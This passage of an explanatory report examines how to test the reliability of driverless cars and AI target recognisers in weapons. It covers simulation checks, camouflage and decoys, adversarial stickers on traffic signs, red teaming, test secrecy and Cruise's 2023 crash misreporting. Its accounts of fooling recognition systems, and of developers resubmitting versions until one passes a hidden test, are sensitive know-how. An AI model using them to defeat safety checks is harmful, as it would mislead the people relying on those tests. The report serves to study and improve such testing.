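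An accurate simulator would also show no failures in 2,000 runs 82 per cent of the time, so the check cannot distinguish it from the bad one. With 95 per cent confidence, 500 road scenarios without a failure show only that the real failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times the true rate in this example.

A failed check is still informative. If the simulator produced 45 failures in 2,000 runs, the testers should have seen about 11 in a road sample of 500. If they saw none, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Either the simulator is wrong or the road sample is unrepresentative.

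Testers could enlarge the road sample, but they would need 30,000 scenarios to see even three failures on average. That would again require the excessive mileage that simulation was meant to avoid.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so testers can more easily compare simulated ones with real ones. But a simulator may reproduce near misses accurately and still get crashes wrong. For example, most near misses might come from braking slightly late, while the worst crashes come from not detecting an object at all.

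Testers could also compare the software's outputs instead of its failures. For example, they could photograph a tractor from 200 positions, simulate the same views and compare the recogniser's score for "tank" in each pair. Every pair provides information, even if the recogniser never makes an error. If the simulated scores are consistently lower than the real ones, the simulator will produce too few false targets. This method only covers objects and views for which the testers have real images.

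### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A car can fail equally often in simulation and on the road, but in different scenarios. The simulated car might fail in rain and the real one in low sun, each in 3 per cent of scenarios. To find out whether a simulator predicts which scenarios are dangerous, testers have to repeat individual simulated scenarios with a real car.

Testers should repeat simulated successes as well as failures on the test track. In an invented example, a car fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated scenarios, and 60 of these failures also occur on the track. The real car also fails in 3 per cent of the 9,900 scenarios that it passed in simulation, which adds 297 real failures. The simulator has therefore found only 60 of 357 real failures, or 17 per cent. Testers who repeated only the simulated failures would never discover the other 297, and the simulator would look useful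 to them.

Zhao and colleagues note that a failure that occurs only in simulation may waste engineers' time, whereas a real hazard that the simulator misses can kill someone. They also said in 2025 that researchers still lacked rigorous ways to measure a simulator's accuracy and convert it into a level of risk.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists reasons for caution in comparing Waymo's collision figures with those of human drivers, including assumptions about how people respond and the limitations of simulation.

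Companies still have to rely on prediction before release. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo can use simulation to predict a crash rate before a driverless service begins, then check the prediction against real crashes. Scanlon, in a paper on NHTSA's website, calls on-road performance the "gold standard". If companies published each prediction beside the later result, outsiders could judge how far to trust the next prediction.

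### What could a weapon tester use as the real sample?

A simulator for a target recogniser needs the same kind of check, but no military can collect real data from a future battlefield to check it against. The table compares three substitutes for that data.

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test range | Vehicles of known identity, repeated approaches, and the real sensor in real weather | Busy streets, unplanned behaviour and the landscapes of other regions |
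| Military exercise | Units moving as they would in combat, with dust, camouflage and human mistakes | Civilians, whom organisers normally keep away for safety, and often the enemy's vehicles |
| Recorded sensor data | Large numbers of real people and vehicles in real places | Certainty about what each object was, and often the view from the weapon's own approach |

Test ranges are best for checking the physical side of a simulation. Testers can park a harvester beside a tank, fly the sensor past both at different heights and times of day, and compare the real images with simulated ones.

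A range is less useful for checking a low false-target rate. Under the assumptions used earlier, the captive-carry flights amounted to about 185 independent trials. If a recogniser produced a false target in 1 in 1,000 trials on average, there would be an 83 per cent chance of seeing none in 185, so comparing failure rates on the range and in simulation would usually reveal very little about the simulator.

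Exercises add movement that nobody has fully scripted. A crew may park badly, leave a hatch open or drive a damaged vehicle, and a recogniser should still identify the vehicle as friendly. But if only soldiers are present, an exercise cannot show how often the recogniser would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

Recorded data can include civilians, and a recogniser can process it many times with little effort. Replaying a recording is more realistic for a recogniser than for a car, because labelling a tractor does not change what the tractor does next. If a simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded traffic behind it cannot react. The recogniser loses this advantage once the weapon turns towards an object, because its camera would then capture views that the recording does not contain.

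**Civilian behaviour in war** is the largest gap. In peacetime, a delivery van mostly drives by day and stops at houses. In a war, the same van may carry a family and their belongings at night without headlights. Its driver may hide under trees or travel close to other vehicles because aircraft have attacked cars on the open road. Soldiers do the same for the same reasons, so software that treats movement or concealment as a sign of a military vehicle may label the van a target.

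Volunteers can act out some of this on a range, but they know nobody will attack them, and their script, like a simulator, includes only behaviour its writers thought of.

Recordings from earlier wars are closer to the battlefield than simulation is, but the people in them were responding to a particular place and the weapons used there. The labels may also be wrong. If analysts labelled a van full of civilians as a military vehicle, testers who trust that label will count the same mistake by the recogniser as a success.

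A simulator can match the range perfectly and still give the wrong answer for a war. Suppose that a recogniser mistakes 0.1 per cent of ordinary civilian vehicles for targets, but 5 per cent of vehicles carrying fleeing families and their belongings. The range has only ordinary vehicles, so both the range and the simulator give a rate of 0.1 per cent. If a fifth of the civilian vehicles in the war are carrying fleeing families, the true rate is:

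0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

Among 2,000 civilian vehicles, this means about 22 false targets instead of the two that the simulation predicted.

Testers can add such vehicles to the simulation, but without real examples they cannot check whether the 5 per cent is right. They can work out the largest error this could cause only if they know how common the unchecked situations are. If those situations make up 5 per cent of encounters with civilian vehicles, and the recogniser might be wrong every time, they alone could produce a false-target rate of 5 per cent, however accurate the simulator is for the other 95 per cent.

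## What changes when an enemy shapes the conditions?

A failure rate measured in tests predicts the rate in use only if the mix of situations stays similar. It usually does on the road, but in war an enemy who learns which situations confuse a target recogniser can make them common. A recogniser that mislabels 0.3 per cent of civilian vehicles in tests could then mislabel 10 per cent in combat, with no change to its software.

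### Why road testers can assume an indifferent world

Other road users make mistakes, but very few are trying to make an automated car fail. How often drivers run red lights or the sun sits low does not depend on how well the car copes. Such frequencies mostly change slowly, and for reasons unrelated to the car's weaknesses, so last year's recordings are a reasonable guide to next year's traffic.

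An enemy has a strong incentive to exploit a weapon's weaknesses. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began to report military trucks with zebra stripes, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). One blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply trucks. The Hornet relies on AI in the last phase of its flight.

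Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer looks like the images a drone's software learned from. Developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

The stripes may not work as a disguise. Thermal cameras respond to heat, which paint may not change, and a Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media (2026) that the stripes would not save the trucks. But even if the disguise fails, trials with plain trucks cannot show testers how the recogniser handles striped ones.

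### The same software at 0.3 and 10 per cent

Suppose that a recogniser mistakes 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets in ordinary scenes, but 20 per cent in one rare kind of scene, such as vehicles half hidden under trees. If the rare kind makes up 1 per cent of encounters, the overall false-target rate is:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

The enemy then moves its forces into wooded villages. The weapon has to search for them there, so half of the civilian vehicles it meets are now under trees:

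0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 10%

| Share of encounters in the difficult scene | Overall false-target rate | False targets among 2,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 22 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 42 |
| 50% | 10% | 201 |
| 100% | 20% | 400 |

More trials of the same sort would not have provided a warning. A random sample of 299 encounters would include about three of the difficult scenes, and the recogniser would have a 41 per cent chance of making no errors. A million random trials would confirm the 0.3 per cent error rate very precisely, but only for a mix of scenes that no longer exists. Importance sampling has the same weakness, since its weights come from the assumed mix.

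Testers who sort their results by scene can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of scenes. In this example, it stays below 1 per cent as long as the difficult scene makes up less than 4.5 per cent of encounters, but the enemy can strongly influence that share.

### Three aims, three errors

An opponent may want to hide its forces, waste the attacker's weapons or provoke strikes on civilians. Each aim depends on a different error, so testers need to measure each error separately.

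| Aim | Typical means | Error it exploits | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide real targets | Camouflage, cover, unusual paint | Missed target | Share of disguised targets missed |
| Waste weapons | Decoys | A worthless object labelled as a target | Share of decoys accepted |
| Provoke strikes on civilians | Mixing with civilians, using civilian vehicles | False target | Share of civilian vehicles labelled as targets |

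Hiding a target can be cheap. In 2023, images showed Russian bombers covered in tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane with tyres on its wings. Missing a bomber does not directly endanger civilians, but retraining the software to catch disguised targets might. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, told the journalists who covered the striped trucks that software trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

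**Decoys** can fool people as well as software. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) reports that a Russian drone flew 200 kilometres in January 2026 to destroy a fake fighter jet. Russia has used decoys too. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* describes a factory producing hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukrainian air defences.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition create a need for decoys that are good enough rather than perfect. Suppose an enemy puts out 40 decoys alongside 10 tanks, and the recogniser classifies 90 per cent of the tanks and half of the decoys as tanks. It will pick out 9 tanks and 20 decoys on average, so more than two thirds of the weapons will hit decoys. Decoys can also protect real equipment by making operators hesitate. UNITED24 Media notes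 that even when operators correctly suspect a decoy, their uncertainty is useful to the side that placed it.

Striking a decoy in an empty field may hurt nobody. Testers should therefore count decoys separately from civilian vehicles, or a recogniser that rejects decoys well could appear safer for civilians than it is.

**Provoking strikes on civilians** can help an enemy if the deaths reduce public support for the attacker. The enemy can do this by moving soldiers in ordinary vans. The attacker may then add vans to the permitted targets or retrain the recogniser to pick out vans that behave suspiciously, and either change puts every van driver at greater risk. Many forces mix with civilians only to protect themselves, but the effect on the recogniser is the same.

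A stricter threshold cannot solve all of these problems, because it makes hiding easier, and an enemy can use camouflage and decoys together.

### Changes that nobody planned

The mix of scenes can also shift without any hostile intent. Refugees may flee in old military-style trucks because no other vehicles are available. If the recogniser mistakes 20 per cent of these trucks for targets, and they make up a tenth of the civilian vehicles it observes, its false-target rate rises to 2.1 per cent, as it would if an enemy had arranged the same mix.

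The remedy is different, however. Once testers know about the refugees' trucks, they can measure how common they are, add them to the tests and retrain the software. The refugees will not switch vehicles to defeat the update, and if anything they have a reason to make their trucks look less military. But an enemy will look for a way around the update, and may copy whatever markings the refugees use.

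An unplanned shift in conditions may hit one of the recogniser's weak points by chance, but an enemy who can see what works will keep working towards the weakest one.

### From averages to worst cases

When the enemy influences how often each scene occurs, an average over past scenes no longer gives an upper limit on the risk. Testers can use the worst case instead. In the example, the overall false-target rate cannot exceed 20 per cent, the rate in the difficult scene, however the enemy changes the mix of scenes.

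Even this limit assumes that the enemy leaves each kind of scene as the testers found it. The 20 per cent is an average over many ways in which a vehicle can be half hidden, and an enemy able to experiment might find an arrangement of branches and shadows that causes an error 90 per cent of the time. Testers could divide the scenes more finely, but the worst result would then tend to rise. If they divided them into single images, the limit would be correct but useless, because almost every recogniser gets some image wrong and its worst case would be 100 per cent.

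The list of scenes will also be incomplete. A test plan built from combinations of object, background and weather will omit zebra stripes unless somebody thinks to include them. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes the range of scenarios that testers might need as "immense, if not infinite". UNIDIR similarly warned in a report on autonomous systems and data that some of these systems' failures would be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

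A usable worst case therefore has to include assumptions about the enemy. Testers might assume, for example, that no more than a tenth of civilian vehicles will be under trees and that the enemy has only certain kinds of camouflage. These assumptions come from military intelligence, and trials of the recogniser cannot confirm them.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks because the defender is unsure what the attacker will choose. Some security specialists reject probabilities for deliberate acts, as people once did for software failures because these were systematic rather than random. The paper argues that both objections misunderstand the nature of the uncertainty. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* had already explored the analogy between system failures and security breaches, but presented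 it as tentative and listed questions that researchers would have to answer first.

The approach is sound, but the result may depend mostly on a guess. Suppose analysts see a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will raise the share of difficult scenes from 1 to 50 per cent, and otherwise expect no change. The expected false-target rate is:

0.7 × 0.3% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.2%

If they put the chance at 10 per cent instead, the answer falls to 1.3 per cent, and testing the recogniser cannot show which figure is right. A rate of 3.2 per cent is also unlikely to occur, because the commander should expect either about 6 false targets among 2,000 civilian vehicles or about 200, depending on what the enemy does.

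### What happened when researchers altered road signs

Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that printed stickers can stop image-recognition software from detecting a road sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such stickers also work against cars that people can buy.

The researchers tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 whose cameras recognise stop signs, 25 mph speed limit signs or both. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using two publicly available recognition models and three published methods. They tested 30 combinations of method, recognition model, car and sign, running each three times at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

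The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the same car, they hid a stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, which had also tested the stickers on software they were not designed for.

Laboratory results can also understate the threat. One of the two methods that worked every time had a published success rate of only 18.9 per cent. The other combinations may be less secure than they seem, because three failed attempts are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 63 per cent.

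Wang and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from memory. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the sticker has a 90 per cent chance of working on each of ten stretches of road, and the results are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so with a 10 per cent chance on each stretch, it has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding.

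By this measure, some methods with published success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent drop to 6.6 per cent or less. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without a long memory resisted every sticker and the car that the stickers fooled had a long memory. Stickers designed on public software may have been a poor match for the software in most of the cars.

Later stages of the driving system can also cancel out an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks caused more than 70 per cent of objects to go undetected but had no effect on the complete system. It also cites a case in which patches on the road made an automated steering system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. Tests of the complete machine are therefore necessary, whether the laboratory results are good or bad.

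The average of 6.7 per cent applies to an attacker who picks a method and a car at random. An enemy who found the combination that worked three times out of three would use it again, so the average would be the wrong figure to rely on for a weapon.

A weapon's errors, like a car's, depend on how it combines successive looks at an object. Suppose a weapon examines an object ten times as it approaches. If a single "tank" label is enough to trigger an attack, a decoy that the software has a 10 per cent chance of mislabelling at each look will draw an attack 65 per cent of the time. If all ten looks must agree, a real tank that the software recognises in 90 per cent of looks will escape 65 per cent of the time. Successive looks resemble each other, so the true figures would be lower, but a rule that protects against decoys still makes it easier for real tanks to hide.

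### What a red team can and cannot measure

A *red team* plays the enemy and searches for ways to make a system fail. To test a target recogniser, it could build decoys, repaint vehicles or park them under different kinds of cover, then see which changes produce a wrong label. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main advantage of red teaming over a fixed set of tests is that it can adapt to the particular system and look for its worst behaviour.

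The share of a red team's attempts that cause an error depends on the team's skill and does not show how often the recogniser would fail in use. The automated search for failures in Apollo's planning software had the same limitation. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), testers can call such a figure a measurement only if they define it in terms of a probabilistic threat model, which specifies what the attacker might do and how likely each action is. For a recogniser, the threat model might describe an enemy who has a week to prepare and is equally likely to use any of six known paint patterns.

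Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, also argue that tests designed to find faults give no defensible estimate of reliability, unlike tests that match later use. In war, the enemy can change the conditions of use after testing, so that the tests no longer match them.

They also warn that debug testing can waste effort on failures that almost never happen in service. This is good advice for a carmaker, but less so for a weapon developer, because an enemy can turn a rare failure into a common one. A developer should rank the failures a red team finds by how easily an enemy could reproduce them, as well as by how often they have occurred.

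If the red team finds nothing, the value of that result as evidence depends on the team. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which deals with tests of AI models, compares the probability that the team would find a failure in a dangerous system with the probability that it would find one in an acceptable system. If these are 90 and 10 per cent, finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a dangerous one, so it multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If both are 90 per cent, finding nothing is no evidence either way.

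Testers could estimate the first probability by giving the team recognisers with known weaknesses and counting how many of those weaknesses it finds. But the planted weaknesses might be easier to find than real ones, and a wartime enemy may have months to search where the team had weeks. Even a very capable team's results can only raise or lower the probability that the recogniser is acceptable. Testers cannot tell from them how many false targets there will be in use.

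### Do limits on place, time and target type help?

A commander can refuse to use the weapon where the enemy has the most opportunities to deceive it. The anti-armour munition described earlier is allowed to search only open farmland in daylight, so an enemy gains nothing from the munition's weakness in fog or city streets. If this restriction keeps vehicles under trees to 2 per cent of encounters, the false-target rate in the example stays at 0.5 per cent.

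Choosing an area with few civilians gives stronger protection. If the search area contains only five civilian vehicles, the weapons cannot strike more than five of them, even if the enemy fools the recogniser every time. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts a version of this argument in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

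The difficulty is that an enemy can respond to the limits themselves:

- **Place.** If the weapon never attacks in villages, tanks will move into villages. The limit still prevents this weapon from striking the people who live there, but it may bring other fighting closer to them. An enemy can also close a main road and send civilian traffic across the farmland where the weapon is allowed to search.
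- **Time.** Attacking within half an hour of a reconnaissance flight leaves the enemy little time to prepare something new. Decoys that were already in place will still work.
- **Target type.** A weapon that attacks only active military radars has little reason to strike a tractor or a bus. The enemy can switch its radars off, or set up cheap transmitters as decoys.

Limits on where the weapon may be used do more to protect civilians than to keep the weapon effective. They do little against an enemy that wants to hide or to make the attacker waste weapons, and the enemy may learn from them where to hide. If the weapon then finds few targets, commanders will be under pressure to relax the limits, and the test results will not cover the wider area this opens up.

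Setting the right limits is also hard. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that it is harder for testers to identify the settings to which a weapon should be confined when it is AI-enabled than when it is conventional. A limit based on the number of civilians present needs a fresh count before each attack, because refugees and the enemy may have moved since the day before.

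## What does secrecy do to the evidence, before and after release?

Outsiders can check many of a car company's safety claims, because crashes happen in public and American law requires companies to report them. Militaries keep most weapon test results secret, and a strike often destroys the evidence that would reveal a mistake. A target recogniser's errors can therefore stay hidden before and after the weapon enters service.

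### How outsiders check a car company

The main American source of crash data is an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. They report less serious crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of damage, monthly.

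The order also covers crashes that the car may have contributed to without touching anyone, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash.

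Regulators have other powers. NHTSA can investigate defects and make companies recall cars, and the NTSB investigates individual accidents. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk, as its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately regulates passenger services.

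The system has serious gaps. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Of the 159 crashes that the IIHS researchers counted as reportable, they could not use 70 (44 per cent) to calculate crash rates because those involved other companies' cars. After removing duplicate reports, the researchers also had to discard about a quarter of the remaining crashes. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

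Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency removes these from the public data while it considers the request. Without them, outside analysts may not be able to tell whether a crash involved software that is still in use, or what went wrong.

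### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The crash described earlier happened on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman, and a driverless Cruise car then ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The human driver fled.

The Cruise car could have moved as much as 100 feet, according to the technology writer Luu's summary of the company's later inquiry. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

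Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, the firm found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. The employees who briefed the officials had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging.

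| Who | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When the full video arrived |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call in which the part with the dragging did not play, then the full video, then a written report that omitted the dragging | 3 October |
| California DMV | By the DMV's account, a video that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | By the commission's account, a phone call saying that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October |
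| City police, fire and transport departments | The full video | 3 October |

The DMV learned from another agency that the car had moved again, according to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that this agency was NHTSA. Dilgassa (2023), an analyst at the Public Utilities Commission, declared that the commission received the full video only after a formal request for data.

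Some of this remains disputed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video for the DMV, but a forensic review could not determine which video the officials saw. Cruise employees said the Public Utilities Commission had declined an offer to watch it. An official stated in a declaration filed by the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) that Cruise had made no such offer that day.

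The written reports are clearer evidence, because Cruise has admitted that the first one was false. It omitted the dragging, even though the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician. Cruise's next report to NHTSA, on 11 October, still omitted it. Luu notes that a paralegal filed this report and that nobody had told them to add the missing facts. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

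The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, as Newsday reports. Three penalties followed:

- The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, as Kachwala and Shepardson (2024) report.
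- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.
- Cruise paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record, under a three-year agreement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, according to Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*.

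As part of the settlement, NHTSA also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by postal code, its important software updates and its cars' known traffic violations. The general crash-reporting order does not require any company to report mileage or to report regularly on updates. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

Self-reporting failed in this case even though Cruise had the facts, a recording and a legal duty to disclose them. Cruise helped correct the record by giving NHTSA the full video within a day, but the DMV found out because two agencies compared what they knew. Police and firefighters had also been at the scene. If a military holds the only recording of a strike and conducts the investigation itself, there may be no second account to compare with its own.

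### The case for keeping weapon tests secret

Secrecy can protect civilians as well as the weapon's users. If an enemy read in a published test report that a recogniser does badly with vehicles under trees, it could move its forces into wooded villages. In the earlier example, that change raised the number of false targets from 6 to 201. Test images can also reveal how well a sensor works and which enemy vehicles a military has been able to study.

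The road-sign experiment provides some support for keeping software secret too, since stickers designed on public software mostly failed against cars with secret software.

This protection weakens once a weapon is in use. An enemy can watch which vehicles it attacks, recover a weapon that failed to explode, and try different kinds of paint. Secrecy may then hide from allies and legislators a weakness the enemy has already found. It can also hide a poor test or an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell what is being withheld.

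Legal reviews are rarely public either. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but it does not require them to publish their conclusions. Outsiders therefore usually cannot see what error rate, if any, the reviewers considered.

Some information is much more useful to an enemy than the rest:

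| Information | Value to an enemy | Value to an outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent trials with civilian objects | Low | Shows the strongest claim the test could support |
| Overall false-target rate | Moderate | Shows performance on the mix of scenes tested |
| False-target rate in each kind of scene | High | Allows a new estimate for a different place |
| Test images and software | High | Allows someone else to repeat the test |

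### What could outsiders check without seeing everything?

A military could publish its test methods without the results, including the number of flights, the kinds of civilian vehicle, the definition of an error and the rule for stopping the test. If it reported using 500 images from each of 20 flights, then with the correlation assumed earlier, even a perfect score would show only that the false-target rate was below about 1.5 per cent. If the military claimed a rate of 0.1 per cent from this test alone, outsiders would know that the evidence was too weak, even though they would not know whether the recogniser had passed.

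Independent testers with security clearance could check the results. NHTSA already has a similar role for cars, since it sees the confidential parts of crash reports. The Pentagon's test office does this kind of work for weapons, although recent cuts have shrunk it. Cleared testers can examine the failures in detail, but the public has to trust their conclusion. A statement that a weapon "passed" is much more informative if the testers also publish the error rate they were trying to rule out and the number of trials.

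Testers can also keep a set of images that the developer never sees. This prevents the developer from training the recogniser on the test, deliberately or by accident. However, the protection wears out if the developer can try repeatedly. A recogniser with a false-target rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 error-free trials. If a developer submits 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass:

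1 − (1 − 0.99^299)^20 ≈ 0.64

Versions of the same software usually make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower. Testers should still limit the number of attempts, record every failure and replace the images regularly. The hidden images also need to include enough tractors, buses and other civilian objects, because secrecy would make their absence harder for outsiders to notice.

Allies that use the same weapon could pool their trials. If three countries each flew 20 error-free flights under comparable conditions, the upper bound on the false-target rate would fall from about 1.5 to 0.5 per cent. The countries would have to use the same software version and count errors in the same way. Each would also have to trust the others to protect the data and report bad flights as well as good ones.

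### Counting false targets after strikes

After a driverless car crashes, there are usually sensor recordings and witness accounts to examine. A strike can leave a burnt vehicle in a place that investigators cannot safely reach. The dead may be impossible to identify, or relatives may bury them before anyone records who they were. A body found without a uniform or weapon may still be a fighter's, because some fighters wear civilian clothes.

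A strike also prevents later events from revealing the error. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar difficulty with safety monitors in cars. If a car brakes and no crash follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to use data recorded beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer may remain uncertain.

Unless someone investigates, false targets are more likely than missed targets to go uncounted. A tank that the recogniser wrongly rejects may later open fire and reveal the mistake, but once the weapon has destroyed a tractor mislabelled as a tank, nobody can discover the mistake by watching what the tractor does next.

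Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 strikes hit civilian vehicles. Investigators reach 200 of the sites, including 10 of those 50, and establish that the victims were civilians at 5 of those 10. If the military treats every other strike as correct, it will report errors in 0.5 per cent of strikes, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Dividing the 5 known errors by the 200 sites visited gives 2.5 per cent, still half the true figure. The military would report more honestly if it put strikes that nobody could assess in a separate category.

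Strike recordings can show what the recogniser detected, the score it gave and how the object moved before impact. To be useful, the record should also include the place, time and software version. A second aircraft can film what happens after the weapon's own camera is destroyed. But jamming may prevent the weapon from transmitting anything.

An operator's approval does not independently confirm that the label was right. If the operator saw only the recogniser's image and label, the approval may repeat the recogniser's mistake. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

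**Civilian-harm investigations** can supply the missing facts about the victims. Investigators interview witnesses, examine hospital and burial records, and compare photographs and satellite images from before and after the strike. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon initially said it had stopped an imminent attack. Journalists interviewed relatives and colleagues of the driver of the targeted car and examined security-camera footage, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake less than three weeks after the strike. An Air Force review later found that the military's surveillance video showed a child in the area about two minutes before launch.

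People rather than software made that identification, but investigators would need similar evidence to confirm that a recogniser had picked a false target. They would also need the military to tell them which weapon hit the site and whether its software had selected the target. From a site visit alone, they may learn that the victims were civilians but not why the weapon hit them.

Two separate counts can help estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose that a military's analysts identify 20 false targets from recordings, outside investigators identify 30 from site visits, and 10 appear on both lists. The investigators have found half of the analysts' 20 cases. If they found the same share of all cases, the total is:

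20 × 30 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different cases, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. If both groups tend to miss strikes in remote areas, the true total is probably higher.

Even a complete count of false targets does not give a false-target rate, because the rate also depends on how many non-targets the weapon correctly rejected. The weapon would therefore have to record the objects it rejected as well as those it attacked. The number of correct rejections has the same role as mileage for cars, and without it a repository of failures like the one in the Senate's draft law could not provide a rate.

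### When does old evidence survive a software update?

Car companies usually keep at least part of their record after an update. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, and the car safety standard ISO 26262 includes procedures for managing changes and for relying on components already proven in use. A pooled record is reasonable evidence of a company's general performance, but it may hide a problem introduced by the latest version.

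Salako and Muhammad recommend recording the software version and driving conditions with each software decision. One of their example groups covers decisions made in dry daytime city driving, at junctions with traffic lights, within a certain speed range and with version 5.2 of the software. Results for version 5.3 would go into a new group, which starts empty. Engineers would then need an argument for why the earlier results should still count.

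Two recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference provide such arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count an earlier version's safe operation as evidence for the new one, assuming that the change was an improvement. A second method also uses engineers' confidence that the software contains no faults, which helps when the new version has little operating experience. The first suits a target recogniser better, because trained image software almost always makes some errors.

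A simpler calculation shows that, as in the earlier example for cars, the number of new trials needed depends heavily on the engineers' confidence in the update. Suppose earlier evidence has made them 95 per cent sure that the old version's false-target rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent, and they are 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the 5 and 10 per cent doubts add up, so the engineers can be only 85 per cent sure that the new version's rate is also no higher than 0.01 per cent. The table shows how many new error-free trials they need to be 95 per cent sure that the new version's rate is below 1 per cent.

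| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Minimum confidence in the new version before testing | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 20 |
| 90% | 85% | 122 |
| 50% | 45% | 317 |

In the last case, the engineers need more than the 299 trials required by a test that uses no earlier evidence. In the middle case, they need 122 independent trials, which would take about 13 flights under the assumptions used earlier. A military that retrains its recogniser every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage may struggle to complete even those flights before each release.

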